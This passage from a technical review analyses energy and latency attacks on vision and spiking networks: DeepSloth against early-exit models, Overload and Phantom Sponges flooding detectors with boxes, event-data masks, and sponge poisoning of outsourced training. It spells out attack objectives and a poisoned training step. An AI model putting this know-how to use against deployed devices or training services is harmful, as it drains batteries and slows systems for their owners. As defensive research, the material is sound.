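These are among the largest energy increases measured for a single picture, but several features of the test favour the attack. Haque and colleagues deliberately chose networks whose energy use varies widely. They measured the power of the graphics processor alone, so the factor for a whole device would be smaller. The attacker also needs a lot of data, since the estimators were trained on 50,000 pictures, each run 20 times, for a total of a million measured inferences. The readings came from a power monitor on the board, which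 would not be available to an attacker who can only hold pictures up to a camera.

An attacker also cannot count on pictures made on one network working on another. Haque and colleagues used ILFO to make inputs on each of four networks and tried them on the other three. Only 4 of the 12 pairings succeeded, in the sense that most of the inputs raised the target's operations and the average increase was at least half of that on the original network. In all four, the inputs were made on a version of BlockDrop.

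### DeepSloth

Ordinary adversarial examples, which are designed to make a network give a wrong answer, seldom slow down an early-exit network. Hong and colleagues tried several standard attacks and found that many made the networks stop sooner. These attacks make the network confident in a wrong label, and a confident network exits early whether or not the label is right.

Their own attack, DeepSloth, pushes every exit towards no label at all. The target is the uniform distribution, in which each of *m* labels has a probability of 1/*m*. The attacker adjusts the pixels to minimise the sum, over all the early exits, of

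−(1/*m*) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p*ₘ*)

where p₁ to p*ₘ* are the probabilities at that exit. For the robin, the confident output of 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02 gives 2.40. The lowest possible value for three labels is 1.10, when each has a probability of one third. This output also has the highest possible entropy, so the attack works against both kinds of stopping rule.

DeepSloth adjusts a picture over 30 rounds and never changes a pixel by more than 3% of its range. The attacker in the study knows the whole model and can alter pictures before the network receives them, for instance by taking over the camera. An attacker with that much control of a battery-powered camera may have simpler ways to drain it, such as taking more pictures, though these would be easier to notice.

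The study scores each network by its "efficacy", the area under a curve that plots the share of pictures that have exited against the share of the network's full computation used. A score near 1 means that most pictures exit almost at once, and 0 means that none exit early. The networks in the table use thresholds that reduce their accuracy by at most 5%. MSDNet was designed around early exits, while the others are standard networks with exits added.

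| Network and data | Efficacy, ordinary | Efficacy, DeepSloth | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, DeepSloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 85% | 17% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 88% | 13% |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 87% | 12% |
| MSDNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.06 | 55% | 7% |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.00 | 57% | 2% |
| MobileNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.02 | 57% | 6% |

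The attack removes nearly all the savings in every case. In this form it also ruins the answers, which an operator would probably notice. But the attacker can keep the answers right by aiming for a distribution that slightly favours the correct label. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, that version left accuracy at 81% and efficacy at 0.02.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that making a separate change for each picture takes the attacker more computation than it adds for the victim. They therefore also tried a universal perturbation, one fixed change added to every picture, which they could compute in about two seconds from 250 pictures. It was much weaker. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the efficacy of MSDNet from 0.89 to 0.85 and that of VGG-16 from 0.77 to 0.62, and accuracy fell to 65% on both. Random noise of the same strength lowered efficacy by at most about 3%. A separate fixed change for each kind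 of picture, such as birds or trucks, worked better, cutting efficacy by 8 to 50%, but it also lowered accuracy further.

### When the attacker knows less

Hong and colleagues then tested attackers who knew less about the victim model. Pictures made on MSDNet lowered the efficacy of VGG-16 from 0.77 to 0.63, but pictures made on VGG-16 lowered that of MSDNet only from 0.89 to 0.87. An attacker who knew that the victim was a VGG-16 but had only a tenth of its training pictures lowered its efficacy to 0.66, and one with half of them lowered it to 0.45. When the attacker trained a copy on CIFAR-100 instead of the victim's CIFAR-10, the efficacy was 0.63.

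DeepSloth pictures also worked against SkipNet, although it has no exits. They cut SkipNet's average saving from about 50% of the computation to about 32%, so it did about 1.36 times as much computation as before. Its accuracy dropped from 94% to 37%.

These results are better for an attacker than those of Haque and colleagues' transfer tests, but both support the same conclusion. An outsider who can make a reasonable guess at the victim's design can undo some of the savings, but needs the model itself to undo nearly all of them.

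### Splitting the network between device and cloud

Many small devices can't hold a whole network of this kind, so an engineer can put the part up to the first exit on the device and the rest on a server. If the confidence at the first exit is high enough, the device uses that exit's answer and sends nothing. Otherwise, it sends the picture to the server.

Hong and colleagues split MSDNet this way and attacked the part on the device. They estimated that a round trip to a nearby Amazon server takes about 11 milliseconds.

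| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures sent to the server | 5% | 67% |
| DeepSloth pictures sent to the server | 96% | 99.97% |
| Average latency, ordinary pictures | 0.5 ms | 7.4 ms |
| Average latency, DeepSloth pictures | about 11 ms | about 11 ms |

The ordinary latencies almost exactly equal the share of pictures sent multiplied by 11 milliseconds, so they appear to be calculated from the estimated round trip rather than measured on a working device. They also leave out the time the device spends running its own layers. A slow or distant connection would increase both the ordinary delay and the attack's effect.

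The paper's headline figure is that the attack amplifies latency by a factor of 1.5 to 5 in an IoT deployment. This factor seems to be the added delay divided by the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker needs to alter each picture. By the usual definition, the amplification factors are about 1.5 for Tiny ImageNet and 22 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 factor is so much larger because the first exit was so effective at ending computation early when there was no attack.

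Hong and colleagues didn't measure energy. The attack may hardly change how much energy the device uses for computing, because the device runs the first part of the network for every picture anyway, and it is the radio that uses the extra energy.

Karic and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate of the extra energy. Their plant-disease camera used 83.7 µWh to take a photograph, prepare it and run its network, and sending a 20-kilobyte photograph over a cellular network took about 591 µWh. Suppose a similar camera sent only the photographs it was unsure of. At the CIFAR-10 rates, the average cycle would take 83.7 + 0.05 × 591 = 113 µWh in ordinary use and 83.7 + 0.96 × 591 = 651 µWh under attack, or 5.7 times as much. At the Tiny ImageNet rates, an attack would multiply the energy by only 1.4, because the camera would already be sending two photographs in three in ordinary use. CIFAR-10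 pictures are much smaller than 20 kilobytes, but a camera in the field takes larger ones.

The attack also increases the load on the server, which in the CIFAR-10 case receives 19 times as many pictures from the device as its owner planned for. If many devices share the server, pictures from the others have to wait, even if no one has tampered with them. Hong and colleagues point out that the owner can limit how many pictures each device sends. That protects the server from overload, but the attacker can still use up the device's allowance, and the device then can't send the server pictures that are really difficult.

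### Flooding an object detector with boxes

A classifier gives one label for the whole picture, whereas an object detector finds each object and draws a box around it. Detectors such as those in the popular YOLO family first produce thousands of candidate boxes, each with a confidence score. Several candidates usually surround the same object, so most detectors finish with non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes the duplicates. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, break it into four steps. With *n* candidates, the work grows as follows:

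1. Discard boxes with low confidence (in proportion to *n*).
2. Sort the rest by confidence (*n* log *n*).
3. Compare the boxes in pairs and calculate how much each pair overlaps (*n*²).
4. Keep the most confident box, remove those that overlap it too much, and repeat with the next one (*n*²).

Twenty-eight candidate boxes make 378 pairs, while 24,000 make about 288 million. The graphics processor handles many pairs at once, and each run has a fixed overhead, so small numbers of boxes make no visible difference to the time. Beyond some point that depends on the hardware, the time rises roughly with the square of the number of boxes.

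The Daedalus attack first flooded NMS with boxes, mainly to make the detector's answers wrong. Phantom Sponges instead aims to cause delay. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) explains that it uses a universal perturbation and tries to keep the real objects in the output. It raises the confidence of false boxes so that they survive step 1, and makes them small and well separated so that they survive step 4. Schoof, Koffas and colleagues later developed an enhanced version in *Beyond PhantomSponges*.

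Chen and colleagues argue that most of this effort is unnecessary. They timed NMS on artificial boxes and arrived at the approximation

time = *s* × (*n*² + *b* × *n*)

where *b* is the number of boxes that survive and *s* depends on the hardware. If every box survives, *b* equals *n* and the time only doubles. In the same experiment, adding more candidates raised the time by a factor of up to 20. So their attack, Overload, raises the confidence of as many boxes as possible and doesn't try to stop them from overlapping. To avoid piling boxes onto crowded areas, it divides the picture into a grid and concentrates on cells where it can still create more. It can prepare 16 pictures in about three minutes, while Daedalus needs about 145 minutes for 10.

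### Overload on edge hardware

Chen and colleagues tested Overload on a Jetson NX, another small computer with a graphics processor, using the two smallest YOLOv5 models and 1,000 photographs. The attack multiplied the median time for the network and NMS together by about 13 on the larger model (from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds) and by about 11 on the smaller one (from 11.5 to 128.9 milliseconds). For most photographs, it made the models produce more than 20,000 boxes, out of a maximum of 25,200.

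A moderate increase in candidate boxes slows the detector little. The least successful attack on the larger model created 4,098 candidates, but the detector finished in 18.7 milliseconds, only slightly longer than usual. On the smaller model, one picture with nearly 12,000 candidates took 22.6 milliseconds, about twice the usual time. A defender who caps the number of boxes therefore has some leeway before the cap makes the detector miss real objects.

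Chen and colleagues also ran the larger model in a continuous pipeline on four processors. The table shows the average time per picture when none of the pictures are attacked and when all of them are.

| Processor | Ordinary (ms) | Attacked (ms) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (data centre) | 16 | 54 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia A10 (data centre) | 14 | 52 | 3.7 |
| Nvidia 1080 Ti (desktop) | 11 | 62 | 5.6 |
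| Nvidia Jetson NX (edge) | 23 | 230 | 10 |

The attacks affect the weakest processor most. The attacker doesn't have to alter every picture. Altering a quarter of them cut the Jetson's rate from 43.5 pictures a second to 12.3.

Overload needs white-box access and a separate digital change to each picture, and it is easy to notice because it destroys almost all of the detector's accuracy. Phantom Sponges also becomes easier to notice as it causes more delay. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, a version that produced about 9,000 boxes preserved 77% of the original detections, and a stronger one with 19,000 boxes preserved 18%. Chen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the comparison, since the attacks have different goals.

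They measured time, not energy, and a detector can slow down without using more energy. A camera that analyses frames continuously keeps its processor busy whether or not it is attacked. A flood of boxes makes it process fewer frames, but its battery may last about as long as before. The battery drains faster if the camera wakes, analyses one picture and goes back to sleep, because the attack keeps it awake longer. If a board draws 10 watts while it works, an extra 0.2 seconds uses 2 joules, or about 560 µWh. That is nearly four times what the plant-disease camera uses in an active cycle, although a device with a 10-watt board would need a much bigger battery.

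### Do the box floods work outside the laboratory?

In *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025), Monteuuis and colleagues tested the published attacks using EVADE, an evaluation framework they built. They varied the conditions that change when a detector goes into a product, including the hardware, the model's file format and its quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and energy. Gu and colleagues note that the running time of NMS also depends on the confidence threshold, on whether only the top-scoring boxes go forward, and on how much the code processes boxes in parallel.

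The attacks didn't produce the delays that their inventors had reported, and they didn't transfer to other models, even within the same family. The later stages of the system could tolerate the delays that did occur. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that the attacks "in their current form" are "just fantasy".

That verdict is too strong for a fully informed attacker. Chen and colleagues measured a tenfold delay on a real edge computer running models compiled for it, but their attacker had the exact model and could tailor each picture to it. EVADE is better evidence about attackers without that access. A box just below the confidence threshold never reaches the computation-heavy steps, so an attack that depends on lifting thousands of boxes over that threshold can easily fail when the model or its number format changes.

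Whether a delay does harm depends on what the device is used for. In Chen and colleagues' test, a full attack slowed the A100 to 54 milliseconds per picture, which is still more than 18 pictures a second. That would be enough for a camera at a bird feeder but may be too slow for a car. *Can't Slow me Down* cites an attack on camera-based driving that raised the crash rate to 95%.

*TrackFlood* (2026) cites the EVADE results as a reason to measure every figure on the hardware that will run the model. It also describes how newer detectors such as YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR do without NMS, a change that may matter more in the long run because a flood of boxes then has no duplicate-removal step to slow down. Older designs will remain in use for some time, however. Chen and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison of underwater detectors for edge devices in which 11 of 12 relied on NMS. Removing NMS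 also leaves other computationally heavy steps in place. *TrackFlood* attacks the tracker, the program that follows each object from one frame to the next, which has more work to do when the detector reports more objects.

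## Are spiking networks on event-driven chips more exposed?

Most neurons in a spiking neural network are inactive most of the time, and an event-driven chip uses very little energy on inactive neurons. Making the neurons more active can therefore raise energy use by more than it would in an ordinary image classifier, where removing every zero might raise it by a third. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, found inputs that made one spiking network perform 2.6 times its usual number of operations with almost no change to its answers. They did not measure energy use on a chip, so the effect on a battery is much less certain.

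### How a spiking neuron uses energy

An ordinary neuron outputs a number. A spiking neuron sends identical short pulses, called spikes, and sends nothing in between. The network runs in time steps, often of one millisecond. Each neuron keeps a running total, its membrane potential, which Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe with this rule:

new potential = leak × old potential + weights of the inputs that have just spiked

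The leak is a number below 1, so old inputs gradually fade. When the potential passes a threshold, the neuron fires and subtracts the threshold from the potential. The network's answer is the label whose output neuron fires most often.

Suppose a neuron has a leak of 0.9, a threshold of 1 and one input with a weight of 0.6. The input normally spikes at steps 1, 2 and 4, and an attacker adds a spike at step 3.

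| Step | Potential, ordinary input | Potential, with the added spike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.14, fires and drops to 0.14 | 1.14, fires and drops to 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.25, fires |

The added spike makes the neuron fire twice instead of once. If the neuron has 200 outgoing connections, the chip has to look up 200 more weights and add each one to another neuron's potential. Each lookup and addition together make one synaptic operation. Some of the 200 receiving neurons may fire in turn. Weights can also be negative, so an extra spike may stop other neurons from firing, and the attacker has to search for spikes that raise the total number of operations.

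The number of synaptic operations is the number of spikes each neuron sends multiplied by its number of outgoing connections, summed over all neurons. Raptis and Stratigopoulos convert this into energy at 23.6 picojoules per operation, the published figure for the first version of Loihi, Intel's research chip for spiking networks.

This way of computing suits sensors that are always on but rarely detect anything. *CarSNN* (Viale, Marchisio and colleagues, 2021) describes how each pixel in an event camera sends an event only when its brightness changes, giving its position, the time, and whether it became brighter or darker. A camera facing an empty corridor sends almost no events, so the chip has almost nothing to process. Anyone who can change what the sensor picks up can therefore change how much energy the chip uses.

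Measurements on a real Loihi chip in *Realtime Facial Expression Recognition* (2024) support this. The chip's cores drew 2.3 milliwatts above idle when processing greyscale pictures of faces, but only 1.2 milliwatts above idle on versions reduced to their edges.

The theoretical ceiling is also high. A neuron can fire at most once per step, so if neurons fire in 5% of steps on average and all have the same number of connections, an attack could increase synaptic operations at most 20-fold. The published attacks have achieved far smaller increases.

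### From photographs to events

Krithivasan and colleagues, who had earlier attacked the zeros in ordinary networks, introduced SpikeAttack in 2022. They turned photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet into spikes by rate coding, in which a brighter pixel spikes more often. The attack slightly changes the photograph to maximise

(total number of spikes) − λ × (penalty for a wrong label)

where λ sets how strongly the attack protects the label. According to Raptis and Stratigopoulos, it raised the number of spikes by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.5 while more than roughly 95% of predictions stayed the same.

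However, the data that make spiking chips worth using come from event cameras, not photographs. An event camera produces a grid of ones and zeros, in which each position stands for one pixel, one direction of brightness change and one time step. SpikeAttack relies on tiny adjustments, such as making a pixel 1% brighter, so it doesn't carry over directly to a grid where each value can only be one or zero.

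Raptis and Stratigopoulos built an attack for event data and tested it on three networks. The first recognises handwritten digits that an event camera recorded as it moved over still images (the NMNIST dataset). The second recognises spoken digits that software modelled on the inner ear converted into spikes (SHD). The third recognises hand gestures filmed with an event camera (IBM DVS Gesture). The attacker has white-box access to the network and can change its input but not its weights.

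### Tailoring the events to each input

The attack gives every position in the grid a score for how strongly to flip it, from no event to an event or the reverse. It then repeats these steps:

1. Turn the scores into partial flips, apply them to the original input, and round every position to 0 or 1.
2. Run the network on the rounded input and count each neuron's spikes.
3. Calculate how each partial flip affects the loss, a number the attack tries to make small, as if the rounding had not taken place.
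4. Adjust the scores to reduce the loss, and keep the best input found so far.

The pretence in step 3 is necessary because a small change in a score usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the attacker would otherwise have no gradient to follow.

The loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

- The force term adds up, over all neurons, *T* minus the number of spikes, where *T* is the number of time steps. A neuron that fires 20 times in 300 steps contributes 280, and one that fires at every step contributes nothing.
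- The preservation term is 1/*z*, where *z* is the number of spikes from the output neuron for the original answer. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) Raising *z* from 1 to 2 lowers the term by 0.5, while raising it from 50 to 51 hardly matters, so the term pushes hardest when the original answer has little support.
- The variance term is the variance of the difference between the original and altered inputs. It favours inputs with few flips.

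The force term treats all neurons alike, although a spike from a neuron with many connections takes more energy. On the handwritten digits, the attack multiplied the spikes by 1.87 but the synaptic operations by only 1.50, so the neurons it activated tended to have fewer connections. Weighting each neuron by its connections might raise energy use further for the same number of flips. Krithivasan and colleagues similarly weighted each layer by its running time or energy use in their attack on ordinary networks.

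### One mask for every input

The second attack is a universal perturbation, here a fixed mask that flips the same positions in every input. Raptis and Stratigopoulos used ten training examples of each class to calculate how flipping each position would change the force term on average. They then selected the most promising positions, with some randomness and a strong bias towards leaving positions alone. Creating the mask took about a minute on an A100 graphics processor, and applying it to an input takes a device microseconds at most.

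They left out the preservation term because the right answer differs from one example to the next. A flip that supports "three" may count against "seven", so the effects largely cancel when averaged across examples. The mask therefore raises activity without preserving the correct answers.

The table compares the two attacks on the full test sets. Operation counts are given as multiples of the count for the unaltered inputs. "Predictions kept" is the share of inputs for which the network gave the same answer as before, right or wrong.

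| | Handwritten digits | Spoken digits | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 98.2% | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| Tailored inputs: synaptic operations | 1.50 | 1.61 | 2.60 |
| Tailored inputs: predictions kept | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Tailored inputs: accuracy | 97.7% | 76.1% | 85.2% |
| Tailored inputs: average time to make one | 4.6 s | 1.1 s | 4 min |
| Universal mask: synaptic operations | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.09 |
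| Universal mask: predictions kept | 91% | 73% | 89% |
| Universal mask: accuracy | 90.2% | 65.8% | 81.1% |

The tailored attack is stronger and harder to notice, but impractical against a live sensor. A gesture recording lasts 1.45 seconds, and an A100 needs about four minutes to find the best altered version. For spoken digits, the search takes only slightly longer than the one-second recording, but the attacker still needs the complete recording before starting. Raptis and Stratigopoulos treat this attack as an upper bound.

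The researchers regard the mask as the realistic threat, but it adds far less work than the tailored inputs. An operator who checks the answers could also notice it, since accuracy falls by 6 to 10 percentage points. On the handwritten digits, the mask delays the network's final answer by about 42 milliseconds in a 300-millisecond recording, which conflicts with the researchers' own requirement that a stealthy attack should not delay the decision. The tailored inputs make decisions earlier on both sets of digits and delay them by only about 6 milliseconds on gestures.

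Both attacks leave a trace in the number of spikes. *Time Is All It Takes* (2026) describes an attack that instead changes a spiking network's answers by shifting input spikes in time, without adding or removing any. An energy attack might shift input spikes in the same way, but it would still have to raise the number of spikes inside the network. The flips may also be easier to see than their share of the grid suggests. The tailored attack on handwritten digits changes only 0.8% of positions, but most positions start empty, so the relative increase in events could be much larger.

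### Getting the mask into a device

Raptis and Stratigopoulos suggest that an attacker could apply a mask through tampered sensor software, a pattern of stuck pixels, a fixed light in the camera's view, or a steady sound near a microphone. They tested the mask digitally, which is closest to the tampered software case.

A light would give an attacker much less control than the gesture mask. An event camera reports changes in brightness, so the light would have to flicker, because a steady one would produce almost no events. The mask specifies flips for each of 1,450 one-millisecond steps, so the flicker would also have to start in time with each recording. The light would mostly add events, whereas the mask can also remove them.

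The study doesn't compare the mask with the same number of random flips. On short text classifications, random strings used nearly as much energy as optimized sponge examples. If random events came close to the mask here too, an attacker wouldn't need white-box access and could point a flickering light at the camera instead. The study also doesn't test whether a mask made for one network works on another.

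### What the mask would do to a battery

The gesture network has the smallest relative increase from the mask but the largest in absolute terms. By the researchers' estimate, an ordinary inference takes 8.98 millijoules (mJ) and one with the mask takes 9.79 mJ, a difference of 808 microjoules. At one inference per second, the extra energy is

0.000808 J × 86,400 seconds ≈ 70 J per day

or about 25,500 J per year, which is 7 watt-hours.

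The mask adds seven watt-hours, or 9%, to the about 79 watt-hours the network would use over the year without an attack. Karic and colleagues based their battery estimates on a 12.95 watt-hour lithium cell. The network would empty six of these cells in a year without the attack, and the added energy is more than half of what one cell holds.

The table shows how long one cell would last. The middle row includes only the estimated energy of the synaptic operations. The last row adds 29 milliwatts, the idle power that Blouw, Choo and colleagues (2018) measured on a real Loihi in *Benchmarking Keyword Spotting Efficiency on Neuromorphic Hardware*.

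| | Ordinary input | Universal mask | Tailored inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per inference (mJ) | 8.98 | 9.79 | 22.22 |
| Battery life, synaptic operations only | 60 days | 55 days | 24 days |
| Battery life, with Loihi's idle power | 14.2 days | 13.9 days | 10.5 days |

With idle power included, the mask shortens a two-week battery life by about seven hours. Including the power used by the sensor and radio would make the mask's effect even smaller. The tailored attack would still cut battery life by about a quarter, but only if the attacker could make a new input every second.

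Even 29 milliwatts may be too low. Blouw and colleagues measured 110 milliwatts while Loihi ran a keyword spotter. They also found that the chip's idle power was about 70 milliwatts higher after running a model than after starting up, possibly because conventional processors on the chip had switched on. At that higher idle power, running the network accounts for only about 11 of the 110 milliwatts. Loihi is a research chip, and a commercial product would probably use less power when idle, which would bring its battery life closer to the middle row.

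### How far to trust the estimate

Raptis and Stratigopoulos acknowledge that they left out static power and the energy for updating membrane potentials, and they name measurement on a real Loihi as future work. *Spiking Neural Networks for Low-Power Vibration-Based Predictive Maintenance* (2025), on monitoring machines for faults, uses a fuller formula:

energy = synaptic operations × energy per operation + neuron updates × energy per update

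If the chip updates every neuron at every step, an attack raises the first term but not the second, so including the updates would lower the amplification factor. *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi* (Davies, Wild and colleagues, 2021) also warns against comparing chips by synaptic operations alone, because this ignores the time and energy used by the neurons' internal workings.

Other omissions could make the attack look weaker than it is. *SpikeBill* (2026), which presents a simulator for such chips, points out that spikes also travel between cores, and that every core waits at the end of each step for the slowest core or the busiest link. More spikes could therefore increase message traffic and lengthen the steps, during which the whole chip draws static power. This matters less when a chip runs at the fixed pace of a live sensor, as Loihi can.

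Such estimates are normal in the field. *SpikeBill* surveyed 17 papers from 2023 to 2026, mostly on spiking versions of large language and vision models, and none reported a measurement on a chip designed for spiking networks.

The absolute figures also depend heavily on the network. Viale and colleagues cite a different gesture network on Loihi that used 0.54 mJ per inference, about a seventeenth of the 8.98 mJ estimate. *TRIP* (2024) notes that the Loihi results in its comparison for this task include only dynamic power, so idle power probably doesn't explain the gap. If the mask raised the lower-energy network's use by the same 9%, it would add about 0.05 mJ per inference, or roughly 4 J a day instead of 70 J.

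## How does tampered training raise the energy of every later input?

In 2022, Cinà and colleagues introduced sponge poisoning, an attack that tampers with a model's training so that the model uses more energy on every input. The attacker does not have to keep sending crafted inputs, and the model is still about as accurate as one trained normally.

Tampered training also raises energy use much more than sponge images do. On a simulated zero-skipping accelerator, the worst-affected network used 57% more energy, compared with the 2 to 4% increase that Shumailov and colleagues got from a single image.

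### Who could tamper with the training

Suppose the maker of a bird-feeder camera has plenty of labelled photographs but no computers powerful enough to train a large network. It sends the photographs to a training service, along with a description of the network it wants and the lowest accuracy it will accept. The service sends back a file of weights. The company tests the model on photographs it kept to itself and, if the model is accurate enough, installs it on the cameras.

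The attacker in this scenario runs the training service or intercepts its work. They can change any step of the training, but they never see the test photographs and have to return a model that passes the test. After that, they need no access to the cameras.

Cinà and colleagues also considered a weaker attacker who takes part in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model together. This attacker controls only a few of the updates, so the researchers designed the attack to interfere with only a small share of the training steps.

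### Counting the nonzero activations

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the model's error as small as possible. Sponge poisoning adds a second goal. It minimises

(error on all training samples) − λ × (energy term on the chosen samples)

The chosen samples are those whose training steps the attacker controls. Because of the minus sign, training increases the energy term while reducing the error. The number λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to energy relative to accuracy.

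On a zero-skipping chip, the natural energy term is the number of activations that are not zero, which mathematicians call the ℓ0 norm. Training can't use this count directly, because it follows slopes and the count has none. The count stays flat as an activation grows from 0.1 to 0.2, and jumps by one at zero. Cinà and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation. Each activation *a* contributes

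*a*² / (*a*² + σ)

where σ is a small positive number. An activation of zero contributes 0, and one much larger than √σ contributes almost exactly 1. The energy term is the sum of these contributions over all the layers.

The table applies this to the four activations from the first section, with σ = 0.0001. The last column shows the ℓ2 norm, the measure of overall size that Shumailov and colleagues used in their gradient search.

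| Activations | Nonzero activations | Smooth count | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.7, 0, 2.0 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| 0, 0.7, 0, 4.0 | 2 | 2.00 | 4.06 |
| 0.01, 0.7, 0.01, 2.0 | 4 | 3.00 | 2.12 |
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 2.0 | 4 | 3.98 | 2.12 |

The smooth count rises when the two zero activations become nonzero, but barely changes when the largest activation doubles, because no activation can contribute more than 1. The ℓ2 norm responds mainly to the largest activation, so training to increase it can enlarge activations that are already nonzero, which doesn't make the chip use more energy.

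Another drawback of the ℓ2 norm is that increasing it favors large activations, which tend to need large weights. This conflicts with weight decay, a small penalty on large weights that most training includes to help the model cope with new data. The smooth count avoids the conflict because many small activations increase it just as well as large ones.

When Cinà and colleagues used the ℓ2 norm in the same training procedure, the attack failed. Across six combinations of network and dataset, energy use rose by at most 1% and usually fell. With VGG16 trained on faces, energy use fell by about a quarter, and accuracy dropped from 77% to between 19% and 27%.

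### The training loop

The attack changes one step of a standard training procedure:

1. Start with random weights.
2. Take the next training sample and calculate how each weight affects the model's error on it. This is the error gradient.
3. If the sample is not one of the chosen ones, adjust the weights to reduce the error, as usual.
4. If it is, also calculate how each weight affects the smooth count. Adjust the weights by −(learning rate) × (error gradient − λ × energy gradient).
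5. Repeat for all the samples, go through the whole dataset 100 times, and hand over the finished weights.

If a weight has an error gradient of 0.3 and an energy gradient of 0.2, an ordinary training step at a learning rate of 0.1 lowers it by 0.03. A sponge step with λ = 1 lowers it by only 0.01. With λ = 2.5, the energy term is larger than the error term, so the step raises the weight by 0.02.

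A very large λ raises the model's energy use but also makes more of its answers wrong, so the attacker has to find a value that keeps accuracy acceptable. Cinà and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 10.

A small σ makes the smooth count more accurate, but if σ is too small, training has almost no slope to follow, as with the true count, which has none. With σ = 0.0001, the slope at an activation of 0.01 is 50, so training pushes that activation up strongly. With σ = 0.0000000001, the slope is only 0.0002. If σ is too large, the formula no longer resembles a count and again rewards the size of activations. The best values in the study were between 0.0001 and 0.000001, depending on the network and the data.

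Tuning these two numbers takes little data. Cinà and colleagues used 100 validation images for each dataset and got almost the same results with the whole test set. The extra calculation in step 4 roughly doubles the work for the chosen samples, which adds little to the total when those samples are only 5% of the data.

### How much energy the poisoned models use

The study covered two networks, ResNet18 with about 11 million weights and VGG16 with about 138 million. Each learned three tasks:

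- CIFAR10: small photographs in ten categories.
- GTSRB: German traffic signs of 43 kinds.
- CelebA: celebrities' faces in eight groups, according to whether the person is smiling, has a slightly open mouth and wears heavy makeup.

The attacker controlled 5 to 15% of the updates. Cinà and colleagues estimated energy use with Shumailov and colleagues' simulator of an accelerator chip that skips zeros. They did not measure it on a physical device.

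The table shows results for the stronger settings of λ (2.5 to 10) when the attacker controls 15% of the updates. The last column gives the upper limit for any attack of this kind, which is 1 divided by the clean energy ratio.

| Network and data | Accuracy, clean → poisoned | Energy ratio, clean → poisoned | Amplification | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 92.3% → 90.9% | 0.749 → 0.922 | 1.23 | 1.34 |
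| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 88.0% → 87.9% | 0.689 → 0.894 | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | 94.7% → 92.9% | 0.767 → 0.967 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| VGG16, traffic signs | 93.3% → 93.2% | 0.708 → 0.956 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| ResNet18, faces | 76.2% → 78.1% | 0.673 → 0.978 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| VGG16, faces | 77.1% → 79.7% | 0.627 → 0.984 | 1.57 | 1.59 |

Tampered training removed 96% of the chip's energy saving for VGG16 on faces and 69% for ResNet18 on CIFAR10, where the saving was smaller to begin with. Sponge images removed 5% to 20% of the saving on the networks in the original study.

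A company that checks only accuracy would probably accept all six models. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.4 percentage points, for VGG16 on traffic signs with 5% of the updates under attack. On faces, the poisoned models were more accurate than the clean ones. Cinà and colleagues suspect that using more neurons with smaller activations makes a model smoother and therefore more accurate on new pictures.

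The share of updates that the attacker controls hardly matters. Raising it from 5% to 15% changed the amplification factor by less than 0.02 in every case. This is probably because ordinary training steps don't undo the sponge steps. The error depends only on the model's answers, and a network can give the same answers with many small activations as with zeros, so ordinary training does little to push activations back to zero. Even at 5%, though, the attacker interferes throughout training, which on CIFAR10 means 2,500 images in each of the 100 passes through the data.

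The company could also set a limit on energy use, but the attacker can stay under it by lowering λ. With λ = 1, ResNet18 on CIFAR10 reached an energy ratio of only 0.847. That might not look suspicious, since the clean ResNet18 in the original sponge study, trained on different images, had a ratio of 0.871. Clean ratios vary so much between networks and datasets that the company can't tell what to expect without training a clean model itself, which it hired the service to avoid doing.

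The effect on a whole device would be smaller than the figures in the table. If the plant-disease camera from the first section had a zero-skipping chip and its network's energy use rose by the full 1.57-fold, each active cycle would use about 27 µWh more, or 18%. If the camera woke once an hour, its battery would last about 5.2 years instead of 5.9.

### Why ReLU and pooling layers change most

Cinà and colleagues compared the share of nonzero activations in each layer of the clean and poisoned models. The share hardly changed in convolutional layers, because they almost never output an exact zero.

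The attack removes the zeros that ReLU layers produce. In some of VGG16's ReLU layers, the share of nonzero activations rose to 100%. In ResNet18 on CIFAR10, it rose from about 50% to about 90% in the first ReLU layer, but by only 10 percentage points in the last. On face images, all of ResNet18's ReLU layers changed a great deal. Cinà and colleagues suggest that larger images may make the attack more effective, which would help explain why CIFAR10 gave the weakest results.

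Max-pooling layers shrink an image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. After a ReLU, a pooling layer outputs zero only if the whole patch is zero. When the attack makes most ReLU outputs positive, all-zero patches become rare, so the pooling layer also outputs few zeros.

Sponge training can remove the zeros through batch normalisation. Training sets the number β in the batch normalisation formula, and a higher β lowers the threshold that a response must exceed to stay nonzero after ReLU. In the earlier example, β was 0.2 and the detailed image produced two zeros. If sponge training raises β to 1.6, the threshold drops from −0.2 to −1.6 and the same image produces none. The next layer can learn to subtract most of the added amount, so the model's answer need not change much.

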